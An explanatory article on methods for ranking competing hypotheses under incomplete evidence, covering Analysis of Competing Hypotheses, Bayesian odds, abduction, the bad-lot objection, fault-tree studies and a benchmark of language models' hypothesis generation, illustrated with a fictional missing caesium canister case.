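# Ranking Competing Hypotheses with Argument Structures When the Evidence Is Incomplete

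## What is the method, and what kind of question is it for?

Ranking competing hypotheses is a way of answering a question of fact when the evidence does not settle it. An analyst lists the plausible answers, works out what would have to be true for each to hold, checks those simpler statements against the evidence, and judges which answer is most likely. US intelligence agencies use the method, though its parts come from geology, law, psychology and probability theory. It has two main forms. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised, uses a table to compare the evidence with each hypothesis. An argument diagram links evidence step by step to the hypothesis it bears on. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore drew such diagrams for legal trials, and the evidence scholar David Schum and the computer scientist Gheorghe Tecuci adapted them for intelligence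 analysts.

The method suits questions that have a definite answer nobody can observe directly. *Intelligence Analysis as Discovery of Evidence, Hypotheses, and Arguments* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from the past, present and future: whether suspect X, suspect Y, both or neither carried out a terrorist attack two months ago, whether a foreign country still holds prisoners from an old war, and whether two neighbouring countries will fight. Each question also concerns a unique case. In *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence*, Schum (2005) has an opinion on whether Nicola Sacco, whom a Massachusetts jury convicted of murder in 1921, was guilty, but he cannot rerun the events a thousand times and count how often Sacco did it. Where long records of similar cases exist, analysts can rely more on counting and have less need for an elaborate argument.

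### The missing canister

The standard training case is fictional. An analyst reads in the Washington Post that a canister of caesium-137, a radioactive material, has gone missing from the XYZ Company in Maryland, which uses it in devices that sterilise medical equipment. The analyst fears a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material, but the first question is what happened to the canister.

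*Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) presents the case as a team exercise. The first member lists three answers: someone stole the canister, misplaced it, or lost it. The second member strikes out "lost", because the other answers already cover it, and adds a new one, that the company is using the canister in a project and nobody checked it out of the warehouse, which leaves three answers to compare.

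So far, though, the analyst has only a reporter's word that the canister is missing. In the textbook version, the analyst breaks "missing" into three simpler statements: the canister was in the warehouse, it is no longer there, and nobody checked it out. Each statement gives the analyst something to check, so the analyst contacts Ralph, the warehouse supervisor. Ralph reports that the register lists the canister as present, that nobody checked it out, that it is not in the hazardous materials locker, and that the lock looks forced.

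The analyst assesses theft in the same way. A security camera shows a person loading a container into a rented panel truck, which suggests a scenario in which the truck came in, someone took the canister from the locker and loaded it, and the truck left. The guard's log puts a panel truck in the car park the day before anyone noticed the loss, and a locksmith confirms that somebody clumsily forced the lock. If there were no evidence that the truck drove off with the canister, the analyst could enter that step as an assumption and give it a probability. The analyst then rates every part and combines the ratings, here by giving the whole the rating of its weakest necessary part, which makes theft "very likely".

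The competing hypotheses have less support. The analyst finds no evidence that the canister was misplaced. Grace, the company's vice president for operations, says that nobody checked it out for a project. This is weaker evidence against the project hypothesis than it seems, because the hypothesis is that somebody used the canister *without* checking it out. In *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2011) also report her statement that none of the company's other projects uses caesium-137, which is stronger evidence. They rate the project hypothesis "very unlikely".

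Once theft ranks highest, the procedure starts again one level up, with the question of whether the thief was a terrorist, a competitor or an employee. The ranking also shows where the evidence is weak. "No evidence of misplacement" means little unless somebody has searched the rest of the site, so a search there is an obvious next step. Hypotheses are used to direct the search for evidence because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly to try them all. Ten items of information allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion.

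A *hypothesis* is one possible answer to the question, and a *sub-hypothesis* is a simpler statement, such as "the truck entered the site", whose truth bears on a hypothesis. *Evidence* is any information that favours or disfavours a hypothesis. In this case, the colour of the warehouse door is information but not evidence, because it bears on none of the three answers. An *assumption* is a statement that the analyst uses without supporting evidence, based on common sense or similar cases.

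Evidence of an event differs from the event, since Ralph could say that nobody checked out the canister even if somebody had. *Credibility* is the probability that what an item of evidence reports is true. *Relevance* is how likely the hypothesis would be if the report were true. Ralph's statement is completely relevant to the sub-hypothesis "nobody checked it out", so the only doubt is whether the statement is true. The locksmith may be wholly trustworthy, but an employee who had lost the key could also have forced the lock, so the forced lock is less than completely relevant to theft. *Inferential force* is the strength of support that remains after accounting for credibility and relevance.

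### Five defects of evidence

Schum gives five reasons why conclusions from evidence are only ever probable, and the canister case has an example of each. Evidence is always incomplete, since an analyst with more time could look for more. In this case, nothing so far identifies the person on the film. Evidence is usually inconclusive, meaning that it fits more than one answer, as an empty locker fits both a theft and a mix-up. It is often ambiguous, as when the film shows a container that may or may not be the canister. It is commonly dissonant, meaning that some items point one way and some another, as when the register lists the canister as present but Ralph cannot find it.

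Lastly, its sources are never perfectly credible. Ralph had easy access to the locker, and the textbook raises the possibility that he was the thief. Evidence can also mislead without anyone lying. Schum recalls an excellent intelligence photograph that led analysts to a wrong inference because a labelling error made them think it was two days old when it was about two weeks old.

Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* that no single system of probability can handle all five of these defects. Ordinary probability measures how strongly the available evidence supports a hypothesis, but in their view it does not reflect how many relevant questions remain unanswered. They therefore want two judgements: how probable the hypothesis is, and how much confidence that probability deserves.

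### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an item of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses. It needs two inputs. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is how likely it was before the evidence at hand came in. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule is then a single multiplication:

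odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are one probability divided by another. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, written for CIA analysts, Jack Zlotnick shortens Bayes' rule to R = P × L, where R is the revised odds, P is the prior odds and L is the likelihood ratio.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose canisters usually go missing through mix-ups, so theft starts as the least likely explanation. Suppose also that a forced lock is six times as likely after a theft as otherwise.

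| Answer | Prior probability | Probability of a forced lock if the answer is true | Product | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 60% |
| Misplaced | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 25% |
| In use in a project | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 15% |

Each value in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of the products, 0.20. The odds of theft against misplacement start at 2 to 5, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 6 gives 12 to 5. The odds of misplacement against project use stay at 5 to 3 because the forced lock is equally probable under both. The forced lock therefore has high *diagnosticity* when comparing theft with either rival, but none when comparing the two rivals with each other.

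A second item of evidence updates the new probabilities in the same way. If the film of the truck has a probability of 40% given theft and 10% given either rival, theft rises to 86%, misplacement falls to 9% and project use to 5%.

This arithmetic requires that exactly one of the listed answers be true. The second multiplication also requires that, whichever answer is assumed true, seeing the forced lock does not change the probability of the film. Two newspapers that copy the same report do not meet this condition. Neither do two laboratories that analyse one DNA trace, an example from Juchli's (2013) review of Schum's *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning*, so the evidence is not automatically twice as strong. The multiplication applies to odds, not probabilities. Schum writes of a suspect who owned the revolver used in a shooting, gives that fact a likelihood ratio of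 5, and says that one may raise one's prior belief in his guilt fivefold. Strictly, the odds rise fivefold, so a prior probability of 30% becomes 68%.

Choosing the numbers is harder. Nobody keeps statistics on forced locks in warehouses that have lost a canister, so the 60% and the 10% are judgements, and the result can depend on them. If we think employees at this warehouse often force locks and raise the 10% to 30%, the same calculation puts theft at 33% and misplacement first at 42%. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick proposed testing the rule on warning of attack, where the competing hypotheses are "imminent attack" and "no imminent attack". The test would redo the analysis of past crises using the evidence analysts had before the outcome was known.

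### Words for probabilities

Analysts mostly report probabilities in words, and a word such as "likely" is of little use unless writer and reader take it to mean the same range of probabilities. Boicu and colleagues, in Tecuci's group at George Mason University, use a refined version of the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, a US directive for intelligence analysts.

| Term | Probability |
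|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 99% |
| Very likely | 80% to 95% |
| More than likely | 70% to 80% |
| Likely | 55% to 70% |
| Barely likely | 50% to 55% |
| Lacking support | 0% to 50% |

On this scale, the forced lock makes theft "likely" (60%) and the film then makes it "very likely" (86%). The group has changed its scale, so the same word can mean different things in its publications. In 2011 "likely" covered 55–75%, though users could choose other words and ranges. The 2016 textbook has five terms, from "no support" to "certain", with no numbers.

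The scale is also lopsided. It has six grades for hypotheses that are more likely true than false and one for all the rest, so misplacement at 25% and project use at 15% get the same grade. It has no equivalent of the 2011 paper's "very unlikely". In the textbook, the lowest grade, "no support", means that the analyst so far has no basis for thinking that the hypothesis might be true, and later evidence may still make it "very likely". The lopsidedness does little harm when the goal is to find the leading answer, but it means the scale can't show a reader which of two trailing answers to worry about.

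### Where the method comes from

The case for listing several answers goes back at least to the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), he argues that an investigator with only one explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and without noticing dwells on the facts that fit and neglects the others. Calling the explanation a working hypothesis helps a little, but investigators grow attached to a hypothesis as easily as to a theory. Chamberlin therefore recommends developing several hypotheses, so that the investigator does not become attached to only one.

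His main example is the origin of the Great Lake basins. Geologists had proposed old river valleys, scouring by glaciers and a downward bend in the earth's crust, and Chamberlin thought that all three had contributed. Unlike the hypotheses about the canister, these can all be true together. Before anyone can put odds on them, they need to be rewritten so that only one can be true, as in "X alone, Y alone, both or neither".

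Chamberlin conceded that the habit has drawbacks, since words can express only one line of thought at a time and students prefer a single explanation, such as that glaciers dug the lakes. A later critic, Johnson, argues in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses: Is It a Chimera?* that it is unrealistic to ask scientists to test every possible answer. In practice, he says, they weigh the possibilities quickly and test one. This objection is stronger for a laboratory that must pay for each experiment than for an analyst at a desk, who can keep several answers on paper and compare them all with the same evidence with little extra effort.

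In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) turned Chamberlin's advice into a routine. Scientists devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude at least one of them, carry it out, and repeat the cycle with the hypotheses that survive. Platt credits Francis Bacon with the logic of exclusion and Chamberlin with the use of multiple hypotheses. One of his examples is Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl's work, which settled whether the two strands of DNA stay together or separate when a cell divides. According to *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, critics have objected that Platt idealised his favourite fields and got some of his history wrong. The larger difficulty for intelligence work is that analysts can seldom run a decisive experiment. Their evidence arrives by chance, from sources of mixed quality, and rarely excludes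 a hypothesis outright, so they have to rank hypotheses rather than eliminate them.

The tools for ranking came from law and psychology. Wigmore published his charts of legal proof in 1913, and Schum considered him the first person to study how networks of inferences are built. Schum had derived equations from Bayes' rule for chains of reasoning before he found that Wigmore had recognised such chains decades earlier. Separately, Heuer wrote articles for the CIA between 1978 and 1986 that drew on experiments about how people judge from incomplete and ambiguous information. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects these articles. Tecuci worked with Schum to put Wigmore's networks into software, in which the analyst supplies the hypotheses, arguments and ratings, and the program combines the ratings.

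## Where do the rival hypotheses come from, and how can one tell that one is missing?

In Tecuci and Schum's software the analyst supplies the hypotheses, so the software cannot rank an answer that the analyst never thought of. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning that produces hypotheses *abduction*. It shows only that something is possibly true. In the scheme of Tecuci and colleagues, the analyst then uses deduction to work out what must follow if the hypothesis is true, and so what evidence to look for. The analyst uses induction to judge from that evidence how probable the hypothesis is. In the canister case, an analyst who reasons from an empty locker to "perhaps someone stole the canister" is using abduction. The analyst then deduces that a thief must have taken the canister out of the locker, and uses induction to weigh the film and the forced lock.

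Peirce described abduction as an inference in three steps. Someone observes a surprising fact, the fact would be a matter of course if hypothesis A were true, and so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that A already appears in the second step, so someone must have thought of it before the reasoning began. Frankfurt also rejected the idea that the pattern is a filter for picking out hypotheses that deserve investigation, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact and all of them would pass. Igor Douven, who wrote the entry, replies that a hypothesis can imply a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so perhaps only a handful would pass.

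For an analyst, abduction is useful as a filter for hypotheses rather than a source of them. The analyst can easily test each hypothesis by asking whether the missing canister would be unsurprising if it were true. Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, a stronger step in which one concludes that the best available explanation is true. Tecuci's group keeps the weaker sense, in which abduction only adds a hypothesis to the list of candidates.

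### Kinds of abduction

The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco sorted abductions by how much imagination they take. In the easiest, *overcoded* abduction, the analyst knows one rule that fits. For example, the register has a check-out entry, and checking out a canister produces such an entry, so perhaps someone checked it out. In *undercoded* abduction several rules fit and the analyst has to choose. Theft, a mix-up or project use would each explain the empty locker, for example. *Creative* abduction relies on a hunch rather than a known rule, for example that the canister never arrived and someone faked the delivery record. In *meta-abduction* the analyst strings several guesses together and acts on the last without checking the others. An official does this if he infers theft from an empty locker, terrorists from the theft and a dirty bomb from the terrorists, and then closes the city centre.

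The philosopher Paul Thagard sorted abductions by what they infer. *Simple* abduction puts a thing in a class to explain one of its features. For example, the man on the film wears the company's overalls, as all its warehouse staff do, so perhaps he works there. *Existential* abduction supposes that something unobserved exists. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an unseen eighth planet, which astronomers soon found and named Neptune. *Analogical* abduction extends a hypothesis by comparison with earlier cases. If past thefts from such warehouses involved an insider, the analyst may refine "theft" to "theft with an insider's help", though the refined hypothesis can never be more probable than the original. *Rule-forming* abduction proposes a new general rule, such as that the company's engineers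 habitually borrow material without signing for it.

Schum noticed that Eco and Thagard classified abductions by different criteria, so any of Eco's four kinds can combine with any of Thagard's four, giving sixteen combinations. The hypothesis that Neptune existed was an existential abduction and, in Eco's terms, an undercoded one, since an error in Newton's theory could also have explained Uranus's orbit.

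Tecuci and colleagues hold that a program can carry out simple, existential and analogical abduction when it has the rules, as in the overcoded and undercoded forms. These make up six of the grid's sixteen boxes. They reserve some of the others, such as simple creative abduction, for human imagination. A list of hypotheses that a program builds from rules will therefore lack any hypothesis for which nobody wrote a rule.

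### Guessing in short steps

An analyst who goes straight from the evidence to complete stories has a very large number to investigate. If there are three possible answers to each of three questions (what happened to the canister, who was responsible, and what they intend to do with it), there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 complete stories. Tecuci and colleagues propose taking the questions in turn. The analyst lists the answers to the first question, looks for evidence, tests each answer and keeps the most promising, and only then proposes answers to the next. This leaves 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 hypotheses to test. With five questions, there would be 243 complete stories but only 15 hypotheses to test.

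The approach saves work safely only if the discarded answers are false. Given the forced lock and the film, the probability of theft was 86%. If the leading answer in each of three rounds were that probable, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all three are true would be 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 64%. A mistake in the first round wastes the most work, because all the later rounds examine the details of a theft that never took place. An analyst can reduce the risk by keeping the second most probable answer in reserve. Tecuci and colleagues also let the analyst go back, since new evidence may call for changing the hypotheses or adding to them. In 2019 they were still investigating the approach, and they wrote of its "potential" to cut the search down to a manageable size.

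### Editing the list

A first list of hypotheses usually needs editing, and Boicu and colleagues show one way to do this in a canister exercise they ran through their team software. Each member first reads the problem and thinks of answers alone. The researchers added this step after internal testers complained that whoever started the discussion had framed the problem for everyone else. After working alone, members can reword an answer, vote for an existing wording, add an answer or reject one.

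The second member, who dropped "was lost" and added the project answer, wrote a note justifying the rejection and reworded the other two answers as full sentences. The third member read the note, agreed, and voted for the new wordings. The software then asked the first member to review the changes, and a wording that lost all its votes disappeared.

Keeping "lost" would have distorted the ranking. An analyst who enters "lost" as well, with the same figures as "misplaced", counts one mishap twice, and the probability of theft after the forced lock drops from 60% to 48%. If the analyst instead divides the 50% prior probability of misplacement equally between the two words, theft stays at 60%, but "misplaced" and "lost" end at 12.5% each. Project use, at 15%, then looks like the second most likely answer, although the evidence is the same. The order of a ranking depends on how finely the answers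 are divided, even when the arithmetic is correct, so the answers should be about equally specific.

A vote doesn't prove the editing was right. "Misplaced" covers "lost" if it includes a canister that fell off a lorry between two sites, but not if it means only a canister on the wrong shelf. The final list also has an overlap, because an engineer could have borrowed the canister for a project and then left it in the wrong room. An analyst can remove the overlap by defining each answer by where the canister is now, or by adding the combination as a separate answer.

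This treatment is hard to apply to some questions. For example, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues that a rule allowing at most one explanatory factor is unreasonably strict for a clinician. He also objects to limiting inference to the best explanation to competing hypotheses, because he thinks it would then have far too few uses. The list grows fast when each combination of causes gets its own entry, as the Great Lake basins require. Three causes make eight entries, counting "none of them", and ten make 1,024.

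### The residual hypothesis

Besides excluding one another, the answers should cover every possibility, because Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed answers, even if the true one is missing. The simplest way to ensure this is to add a *residual hypothesis*, "none of the listed answers". The canister list needs one because the newspaper may have been wrong, the canister may never have arrived, or someone may have sent it to another site by mistake.

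It is hard to say how probable the forced lock would be if none of the listed answers were true, since "none of these" could mean almost anything. The table, whose figures are invented, gives this residual hypothesis a prior probability of 10%, reduces the other priors in proportion, and uses two different values for the probability of the forced lock under the residual hypothesis.

| Answer | Prior probability | After the forced lock, if it has a probability of 10% under "none of these" | After the forced lock, if it has a probability of 60% under "none of these" |
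|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 18% | 57% | 45% |
| Misplaced | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| In use in a project | 27% | 14% | 11% |
| None of these | 10% | 5% | 25% |

Adding the residual hypothesis does not change the odds between the listed answers, which are 12 to 5 for theft against misplacement in both columns. It therefore cannot reorder them, but it changes how much anyone should believe the top-ranked one. Theft is "likely" in one column and "lacking support" in the other, where "none of these" also ranks above misplacement.

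The residual hypothesis also helps the analyst notice that an answer is missing. Evidence that is improbable under every listed answer is a sign of this. Suppose the analyst has reached the 57% column when the supplier reports that it has no record of ever shipping the canister. Say this report would have a probability of 1% under each of the three listed answers and 20% if none of them is true. Then "none of these" rises from 5% to 53%, and theft falls to 28%. An analyst who compared only the listed answers would see no change, because the report is equally improbable under all three.

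### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) objected to inference to the best explanation in general, because the best explanation on a list may be "the best of a bad lot" if the true one isn't there. To rely on the rule, we would have to think we are somehow predisposed to hit on the right explanation whenever we draw up a list, and he sees no reason to believe that. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the rule would still face this problem even if the best of all possible explanations were generally true, because the best one somebody has thought of may be a different one.

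One reply is to add the residual hypothesis, that none of the others is true, so that the list must contain the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) finds this weak. "Neither of these two theories is true" makes no concrete predictions, so it will rank low as an explanation even when a theory nobody has formulated would beat every other entry. This is the same problem as the missing number in the table above.

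Two other replies change the rule. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton allow the inference only when the best explanation is also satisfactory, or good enough, but nobody has supplied a criterion for that. Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion to match the premise. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its listed rivals, he allows us to infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are.

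Dellsén (2017), in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, calls replies of this sort revisionary, because they concede that the rule needs reformulating. Reactionary replies reject the objection itself, and Dellsén examines three. Lipton argued that a comparison can always be turned into an absolute judgement, for instance by comparing a hypothesis with its denial, since one of the two must be true. He also argued that the objection undermines itself, because it relies on the premise that people can rank explanations well, which they could not do unless they were generally disposed to have the true theory available. Schupbach replies that a form of inference is not at fault when the hypotheses it is applied to are poor, just as a valid deduction is not at fault when its premises are false. Dellsén concludes that none of these replies weakens the objection.

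Schupbach's point seems right as a defence of the rule, but it doesn't help an analyst much, who is responsible for the material as well as the inference. Davey's proposal in *There Are No Bad Lots* (2024) suits the analyst better. It allows one to infer the best explanation only once one has justified beliefs about all the *easily available* explanations, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. Before announcing a theft in the canister case, the analyst would have to ask the supplier, the other sites and the haulage firm what else could have happened.

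Van Fraassen says we have no reason to think the truth is on our list. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford uses the historical record to argue that we have reason to think it often isn't. Scientists frequently accept a theory because it beats the rivals they can think of, and they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. In one of Stanford's cases, Charles Darwin explained heredity by supposing that the parents' bodies send out particles that build the offspring. He did not consider that parent and child might be alike because the same hereditary material had shaped both.

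Critics reply that Stanford's examples feature individuals, while modern science has large communities that search much more widely. Stanford answers that grant committees and peer review favour cautious ideas. Others say that a successor theory often keeps much of the old one, so failing to think of it mattered less than it seems. The argument is strongest for fundamental theories, where nobody knows how many possibilities there are. By contrast, only a limited number of things can have happened to a missing canister, and most of them are familiar. One might hope that with ordinary questions, people would at least notice when a common answer was missing from the list.

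### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested that hope with an experiment in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper. Fault trees are diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into functional categories. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, each with detailed causes beneath it, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

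*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which some students saw the full tree and others saw a version with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
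|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other problems" should have been* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

When the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed from the tree, the probability people gave to "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, but it less than doubled. They assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% only because other causes had been removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. Psychologists later generalised such findings in support theory, an account of how an event's description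 changes its judged probability.

The experimenters also found professional mechanics, with about fifteen years of experience on average, "almost as insensitive" as the students. That seems a little harsh. The 16 mechanics who saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief gave "all other problems" 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1% judging by the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. They moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students on the same tree. The groups are small, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully.

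Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three possible reasons why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters (credibility). If the problem is availability, asking people to list causes before they see the tree should help, much as Boicu's team members think alone before reading one another's answers. If it is credibility, the analyst might do better to tell reviewers that the list is a rough draft.

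Judging by the experiment, an analyst who sees three answers for the canister and gives "none of these" 10% has probably set that figure too low. No correction factor is safe, because the size of the error varied even within this one experiment. It would be better to get the figure from someone who has not seen the list, or to have that person draw up a separate list and count the answers missing from the first.

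*Facts vs. Fears* also gives reasons why experts leave things out, which can serve as a checklist. Experts overlook human error, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where badly trained operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems. They treat safeguards as independent when one event can disable them all. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables were not kept apart. They also forget that people respond to safety measures, as when levees encourage building on a flood plain. Checking the canister list for human error would mean asking whether a clerk made a mistake in the register.

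### Hypotheses from language models

Large language models can propose hypotheses without anyone writing rules for them, and they might fill some of these gaps. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark that measures how well they do this. Its 988 cases come from biomedical science, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, computer operations and accident investigation. Each case starts from a finished document, such as an official accident report. An AI agent rewrites it to describe the facts as they stood before anyone had reached a conclusion, and a second agent checks that the new version doesn't reveal the answer. Human experts inspected 60 of the cases and passed 92% of those.

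Fifteen models then read the cases and proposed hypotheses, with reasons. A model submits one hypothesis per case in the scientific fields and any number in the other three. Since a case can have many good answers, HypoArena compares submissions with each other instead of marking them against a key. Another language model decides which of two submissions for the same case is better, and by how much, on criteria such as grounding in the facts, insight, breadth and how distinct the hypotheses are. It judges each pair twice with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for whichever comes first. A statistical model, Bradley-Terry-Davidson, turns the results into ratings around a baseline of 1,500.

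The researchers also entered the hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents as an anonymous competitor. These hypotheses came fourth with a rating of 1,591, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1,654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1,653) and GPT-5.4 (1,631). The weakest model, Kimi K2.5, had a rating of 1,290. With a different model as judge, the expert hypotheses came seventh. To check the first judge, human experts made 1,500 comparisons. Their ranking agreed closely with the judge's overall (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order), but the correlation was only 0.53 in biomedical science.

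This does not quite show that the top models think of better hypotheses than experts do, because GPT-5.4 had extracted and rewritten the experts' hypotheses. The result also depends on the scoring. When the judge gave each submission marks out of five instead of comparing pairs, the expert-derived hypotheses ranked above those of every model. None of the criteria measures whether the list included the true explanation, which is what an analyst who fears a bad lot most wants to know. The accident reports would make it possible to count how often it did, because the investigators went on to establish the causes.

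Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose from twelve structured techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including structured brainstorming and Heuer's ACH, and apply the chosen ones in sequence before answering. Nine models gained and six lost, and the average change was almost zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. A model's performance without the techniques did not predict whether they would help it.

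The researchers suggest "candidate compression" as one possible cause of the losses. In several of the records they inspected, a model worked out many plausible explanations in the intermediate steps and then left most of them out of its final answer. This would be a form of the fault-tree problem in which the model itself removes the branches. Compression probably doesn't explain all the losses, though. Twelve of the fifteen models did better with the techniques in accident investigation, where a model may submit any number of hypotheses, while thirteen did worse in biomedical science, where it submits only one. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 129 points in social science, another single-hypothesis field, and only 9 in accident investigation, where dropping good candidates should have hurt it most.

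## How does a table of evidence against hypotheses rank the rivals?

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the available information supports it, and stop looking if it does, which is easier than comparing the evidence with every hypothesis. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he objects that much of this information would support the rival answers equally well. Analysts who test one answer at a time don't notice this. Few people can keep five hypotheses and a dozen reports in mind at once, so ACH puts them in a table.

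### The eight steps

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. Heuer recommends that analysts with different backgrounds do this together and collect every idea before judging any. He says there is no correct number, but thinks more than seven may be unmanageable. When the group shortens the list, it may drop hypotheses that the evidence disproves but should keep those that merely lack evidence. His main example is deception by an opponent, because a well-planned deception leaves little evidence.

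In step 2, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Heuer includes the analyst's own assumptions, such as how a government usually behaves in a crisis, because these often decide the conclusion. The analyst also considers what evidence to expect if each hypothesis were true, and records what is missing. If the question is whether a country will attack, the preparations it has not made may matter more than the ones it has.

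In step 3, the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks each cell as consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable. A double I can mark a strong inconsistency. For the missing canister, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Stolen | Misplaced | In use in a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canister is not in the locker | C | C | C |
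| The register shows no check-out | C | C | C |
| Somebody forced the lock | C | I | I |
| A film shows a person loading a container into a rented truck | C | I | I |
| Grace says that no project uses caesium-137 | C | C | II |
| *Number of inconsistent items* | *0* | *2* | *3* |

The analyst fills in the table one row at a time, judging how well an item of evidence fits every hypothesis before moving to the next item. Heuer considers this the most important step and the one analysts are most likely to misunderstand, because they naturally take one hypothesis and go through the evidence for it. Working across the rows shows each item's diagnosticity, which is how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is.

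In the canister matrix, the empty locker and the register have no diagnosticity, because all three answers predict them. The project hypothesis predicts a clean register because it supposes somebody took the canister without signing for it. The forced lock and the film separate theft from the other two answers, and Grace's statement separates project use from the rest. Heuer's example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives Saddam Hussein's public statement the same mark under every hypothesis, because Saddam might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

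Step 4 is to refine the matrix. The analyst rewords, merges or adds hypotheses, adds any missing factor that has influenced the judgement, and moves the rows with no diagnosticity (here, the first two) to a separate record.

In step 5, the analyst works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely, which puts theft first, misplacement second and project use last. Heuer gives the Cs little weight because anyone can compile a long list of evidence that is consistent with a reasonable hypothesis, and the same evidence may fit its rivals. One clear inconsistency, however, may be enough to reject a hypothesis.

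In step 6, the analyst finds the few items of evidence that decide the result and asks what would follow if they were wrong. The lock and the film decide how theft and misplacement rank against each other. If Ralph forced the lock to hide his own mistake and the container on the film held something else, the two hypotheses would tie, with no evidence inconsistent with either. In step 7, the analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are, so that decision-makers can prepare for the less likely ones too. In step 8, the analyst lists future observations that would change the ranking, such as someone offering caesium for sale. Heuer recommends doing this in advance because it makes such observations harder to explain away later.

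### Comparing the count with Bayes' rule

Heuer calls the ranking by inconsistencies rough, because some items matter more than others and a plus or minus cannot show degrees of consistency. In an invented example that shows how far wrong the ranking can go, hypotheses A and B start out equally probable, and there are three independent items of evidence. An item counts as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its probability is below 50% when that hypothesis is true.

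| Item | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Inconsistent with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 2 to 3 | A |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 2 to 3 | A |
| 3 | 60% | 3% | 20 to 1 | B |
| All three | 9.6% | 1.08% | 8.9 to 1 | A twice, B once |

The count ranks B first because B has fewer inconsistencies, but the likelihoods favour A by about 9 to 1, which makes A 90% probable. The count treats the three inconsistencies as equal, although items 1 and 2 are only slightly more probable under B, while item 3 is very improbable under B. It would take eight items like item 1 to outweigh item 3.

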